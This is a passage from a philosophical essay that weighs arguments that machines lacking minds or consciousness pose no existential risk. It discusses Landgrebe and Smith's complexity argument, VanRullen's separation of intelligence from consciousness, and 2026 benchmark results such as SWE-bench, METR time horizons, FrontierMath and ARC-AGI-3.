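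Bishop therefore accepts premise 2 and rejects premise 1. A machine's ability to do enormous harm depends on the few things it does well or badly and on what people have connected it to, not on whether it could match every human faculty, which is a question for the philosophy of mind. Unlike Bostrom's machines, Bishop's do not outwit anybody, and people could refuse to arm them. But his examples show that someone can be as sceptical as Searle about computer minds and still doubt that humanity is safe from computers.

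### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith defend the most ambitious version of this claim. Their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argues that no machine will ever have general intelligence. Saba (2022), in a review with the same title, called it "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI".

Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) summarizes Landgrebe and Smith's argument that building a general intelligence would require engineers to emulate in software the kind of system that produces human intelligence. They argue that this system is complex, and that mathematics cannot model complex systems well enough for a computer to emulate them. A complex system in their sense, such as the weather or an economy, takes in energy, exchanges parts with its surroundings and keeps changing how it works, so no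 fixed set of equations describes all of it. A clock may be complicated, but it is not complex in this sense, because equations describe it.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, put the mathematical point in terms of ergodicity. A process X is ergodic, roughly, if its average along one long history equals its average over all possible histories:

(1/*T*) ∫ X(*t*) d*t* → E[X] as *T* grows

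They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters in which this fails. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies your wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. If you start with £100, after two rounds you are equally likely to have £225, £90, £90 or £36. The average is £110.25, but three in four players have lost money. After twenty rounds the average is about £265, while a player with ten wins and ten losses has about £35. Any one player can infer very little about their own prospects from the average over all players.

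Machine learning depends on averages too. Training adjusts a program *f* to reduce its average error on *n* examples,

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

where ℓ measures how far each answer is from the right one. A low average is a guide to later performance only if later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life keeps changing the distribution, so training can never guarantee that a program will cope.

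That is true, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that the program will fail. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of code model it perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. If so, their argument must rest on something other than non-ergodicity. People have no guarantee either. A railway manager who had planned the 2020 timetable from the previous ten years' passenger numbers would have been badly wrong. She would have coped by noticing her mistake and changing the timetable, and a program can also revise its forecasts when they fail.

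In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) asks whether people really cope with complex systems such as hurricanes and stock market crashes. If they do, they rely on rough approximations, and computer models are among the best of these. If rough approximations are not good enough, people don't cope, and a machine could fail in the same way without being less intelligent than they are.

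Landgrebe and Smith also argue that nobody could simulate a brain. Their opponents say that a brain is a physical system and a powerful enough computer could simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this would require the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and that nobody can get these. They are probably right about that. Biologists have mapped all the connections in a roundworm with only 302 neurons, but according to Astral Codex Ten they still cannot model its behaviour.

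But "emulating" might mean two things. A meteorologist who can't predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land may still be able to build a simulated one that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Simon says that engineers who want general intelligence need only the second kind of emulation, because they are trying to build something with human-level intelligence, which need not be as complex as a human being or resemble any particular person. His objection is hard to answer, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a model of Kasparov's brain, or even a worm's.

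Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they accept that evolution, a physical process, produced human intelligence. It did so without a mathematical model of anything. They can reply that a computer differs from a brain because it runs only algorithms, and algorithms implement models. However, nobody writes down the model in a trained network. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) call such a model "implicit" mathematics, because feeding data into a machine produces the equations. Mathematics has not settled how much training can find this way, and it looks like a question for experiment.

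The book's separate thesis about the will is that "there cannot be a machine will", because every AI application rests on human intentions, according to University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022). The abstract of Thomson's interview about the book, *Where this is no will there is no way* (2023), adds that algorithms are not the sort of thing that can want. This thesis adds little to the case against Bostrom, because whether a machine could have a will doesn't matter if none ever becomes highly capable, and a functional goal is enough to make a highly capable machine dangerous.

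Astral Codex Ten's reviewer suggests that Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complexity may count against the safety of AI, although their book is subtitled "Artificial Intelligence without Fear". People regularly build complex systems that they don't understand. If intelligent machines turned out to be systems of this kind, nobody could model them well enough to prove them safe.

### Abilities that might need experience

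Vinding, whose objection to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence concerned ethics and the science of mind, thinks it is a mistake to treat consciousness as a side issue. He says an unconscious entity working in the philosophy of mind would not understand what the question of consciousness was about. He thinks this ignorance would also hold it back in psychology and the theory of knowledge. A forum post, *The intelligence-sentience orthogonality thesis*, names the opposite view, that a system's intelligence is more or less independent of whether it feels anything.

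Some tasks require experience by definition. People who don't have a toothache can't report how their toothache feels, however clever they are. In other tasks, experience is only the means people happen to use. A dentist may remember her own toothache when she judges how much anaesthetic a patient needs, but a program might judge better from the patient's pulse and medical records. Vinding's examples are mostly of the first kind. Chemistry research, planning and computer security look like the second, and Bostrom's scenario depends on abilities like these.

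*Raging robots, hapless humans* (Leslie, 2019), a hostile review of Russell's *Human Compatible*, raises the related question of what intelligence is. Leslie struggles to find any intelligence in Russell's example of a household robot that cooks the family cat to feed a hungry child. He calls Russell's account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent" and is not convinced that a "second intelligent species" will ever arrive.

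This is closer to Pinker's remark about artificially stupid machines than to an argument from consciousness. If intelligence includes knowing what a family would never eat, the robot lacks some of it. But Russell uses the word to mean success in achieving a given objective, and by that standard the robot might plan the meal very well. Leslie could reasonably reply that a robot so ignorant of families would also fail at much else, but that would be a prediction about its abilities, which observation could confirm or refute.

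### Intelligence and consciousness as separate scales

Rufin VanRullen, a neuroscientist at the French research agency CNRS, thinks people fear conscious machines because they confuse consciousness with intelligence. His paper *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He plots intelligence and consciousness on separate axes of a graph, where, to a first approximation, the risk to humanity rises with intelligence and does not change with consciousness.

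He asks us to imagine a magic wand that makes an existing AI conscious without changing its abilities. The result, he says, would be a conscious being with the intelligence of a cockroach, or perhaps a mouse, and it is hard to see how that would lead to doomsday. The comparison underrates current systems, but the point holds without it, because adding consciousness alone would not enable a machine to do anything new.

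Premise 1 says that consciousness is *necessary* for danger. The wand shows only that it is not *sufficient*, so VanRullen needs a different example to answer the premise. He quotes one from Russell, in which you analyse some code and find that running it will destroy the human race. You then learn that the code also produces consciousness. Russell says, correctly, that this should not change your prediction at all. But the example starts from code that is already capable enough to destroy everyone. It doesn't establish the disputed point, that such code could exist without producing consciousness.

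VanRullen takes this possibility seriously and calls it "conscious supremacy", a term he adapts from the researcher Ken Mogi. Scientists have suggested that consciousness serves functions in the brain such as forming concepts, monitoring one's own thinking and reasoning deliberately. If a machine can't do these things without consciousness, then enlarging present systems will eventually stop making them more capable. This does not reassure VanRullen, because companies that wanted more capable machines would then have to build conscious ones, and might do so without realising it. The need for consciousness would protect people only if no computer could be conscious, as premise 2 claims.

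Consciousness might also lower the risk. A being that has felt pain may be able to feel for others, so a conscious machine might be less inclined to hurt people. At least two companies give this as a reason to pursue artificial consciousness. VanRullen claims only that this effect is conceivable, and he notes that conscious human beings have produced nuclear weapons and global warming. He adds that consciousness could also increase the risk, because people might mistreat a harmless machine they did not recognise as conscious, which might turn it against them.

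He is writing about phenomenal consciousness, but much of the appeal of premise 1 comes from access consciousness. If a delivery planner has stored the fact that a bridge is closed but cannot use it when picking a route, it will send the van to the bridge. Plausibly, no system could be highly capable if it could not use its information.

| What "mind" means | Does high ability need it? | Do computers lack it? |
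|---|---|---|
| Access consciousness | Probably, at least for flexible planning | Not entirely |
| Phenomenal consciousness | Nobody has shown that it does | Many philosophers think so, but nobody has proved it |

The argument needs both premises to be true in the same sense. It seems stronger than it is because a reader can accept premise 1 while thinking of access and premise 2 while thinking of experience.

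VanRullen says that something like access consciousness trivially exists in most recent AI systems, since the results of some computations serve as inputs to others. This standard is too low, because a pocket calculator with a memory key would meet it. Under Global Workspace Theory, which is more demanding, the brain selects some information and makes it conscious by broadcasting it to the systems responsible for perception, memory, language and action.

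In July 2026, Transformer Circuits, a site for research on the inner workings of language models, reported a workspace-like structure in such models. Such a structure bears on access only to the extent that information in it reaches the rest of the system. It would be evidence of experience only for someone who already accepted that a workspace is enough for experience. According to Integrated Information Theory, a rival account, conventional computer hardware cannot be conscious, whatever program it runs. Engineers have also built workspaces into networks to improve their performance. If that succeeds, it will show that broadcasting information is useful, but it will not settle the two theories' dispute over whether the network feels anything.

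### Measurements from 2026

Landgrebe and Smith distrust the test scores cited as evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading systems scored nearly 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. OpenAI staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions, which suggests that the answers were in the training data. On SWE-bench Pro, a later test that used private code to keep the answers out of training data, leading models at first scored about 23 per cent.

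Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the later test was also harder. They do not mention that the earlier test's two faults skew scores in opposite directions. Leaked answers raise a model's score, but some of the flawed problems rejected correct solutions, which lowers it. The audit shows that the score was unreliable, but it does not show that the true score was low. Landgrebe and Smith concede this when they say that compromised tests do not vindicate their thesis.

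They also predict that machines will fail tests that developers keep out of the training data, renew continually and protect from optimisation. Their reason is that machines cannot cope with what they have not already seen. No test in use meets all these conditions, but three sets of results from 2026 bear on the prediction and on the wider claim about ability.

| Measure | Earlier result | Result in 2026 |
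|---|---|---|
| METR's 50 per cent time horizon | 214 minutes (GPT-5, August 2025) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, March) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5 per cent (July 2025) | 97.6 per cent (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5 per cent (March 2026) | 62.7 per cent (GPT-6 Astra, September) |

METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The earlier figure comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and a correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. These results count against the idea that a machine without understanding can manage only short, routine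 steps. They do not show that the models are reliable, since a model fails half the time on tasks at its horizon.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems run by the institute Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reported both scores, and added that GPT-6 Astra later solved the one problem that no AI had solved. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set between them and reduced it from 50 problems to 43. Even so, anyone who thought such problems required an insight that computers lack must now accept either that Astra has the insight or that the problems didn't require it. The scores don't refute Penrose's argument, because it concerns a special kind of sentence that is not among these problems.

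ARC-AGI-3 is the closest of the three to the test that Landgrebe and Smith ask for. It puts the player into small, unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, does not publish the environments used for these scores. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects every model to the test in the same way. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context.

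Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines cannot cope with anything absent from their training. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that developers can practise on similar games, and that the gap between the two scores shows how much depends on the surrounding software. They could also say that each environment has fixed rules, which makes it a logic system in their sense. That would preserve their thesis about open-ended environments, but it would concede that machines can work out unfamiliar rules for themselves. In 2022, Smith denied that machines could discover the rules of just any activity in an open environment, so his denial would have to depend entirely on the environment being open.

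These results do not indicate whether the machines feel anything. A defender of premise 1 may take them as evidence that computers are becoming conscious, and a defender of premise 2 as evidence that hard mathematics does not need consciousness. The results also leave open whether machines will become as capable as Bostrom supposes, because none of the tests requires a machine to control a body among moving people or to get its way against opponents trying to mislead it.

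A sceptic can respond to each new result by raising the level of ability said to require a mind, so the claim is testable only if someone names the level beforehand. Landgrebe and Smith did so in 2022, when the University at Buffalo reported their view that no one could engineer a machine to rival a crow's cognitive performance. This is a good test because a crow finds food and avoids cats in places that nobody has prepared for it.
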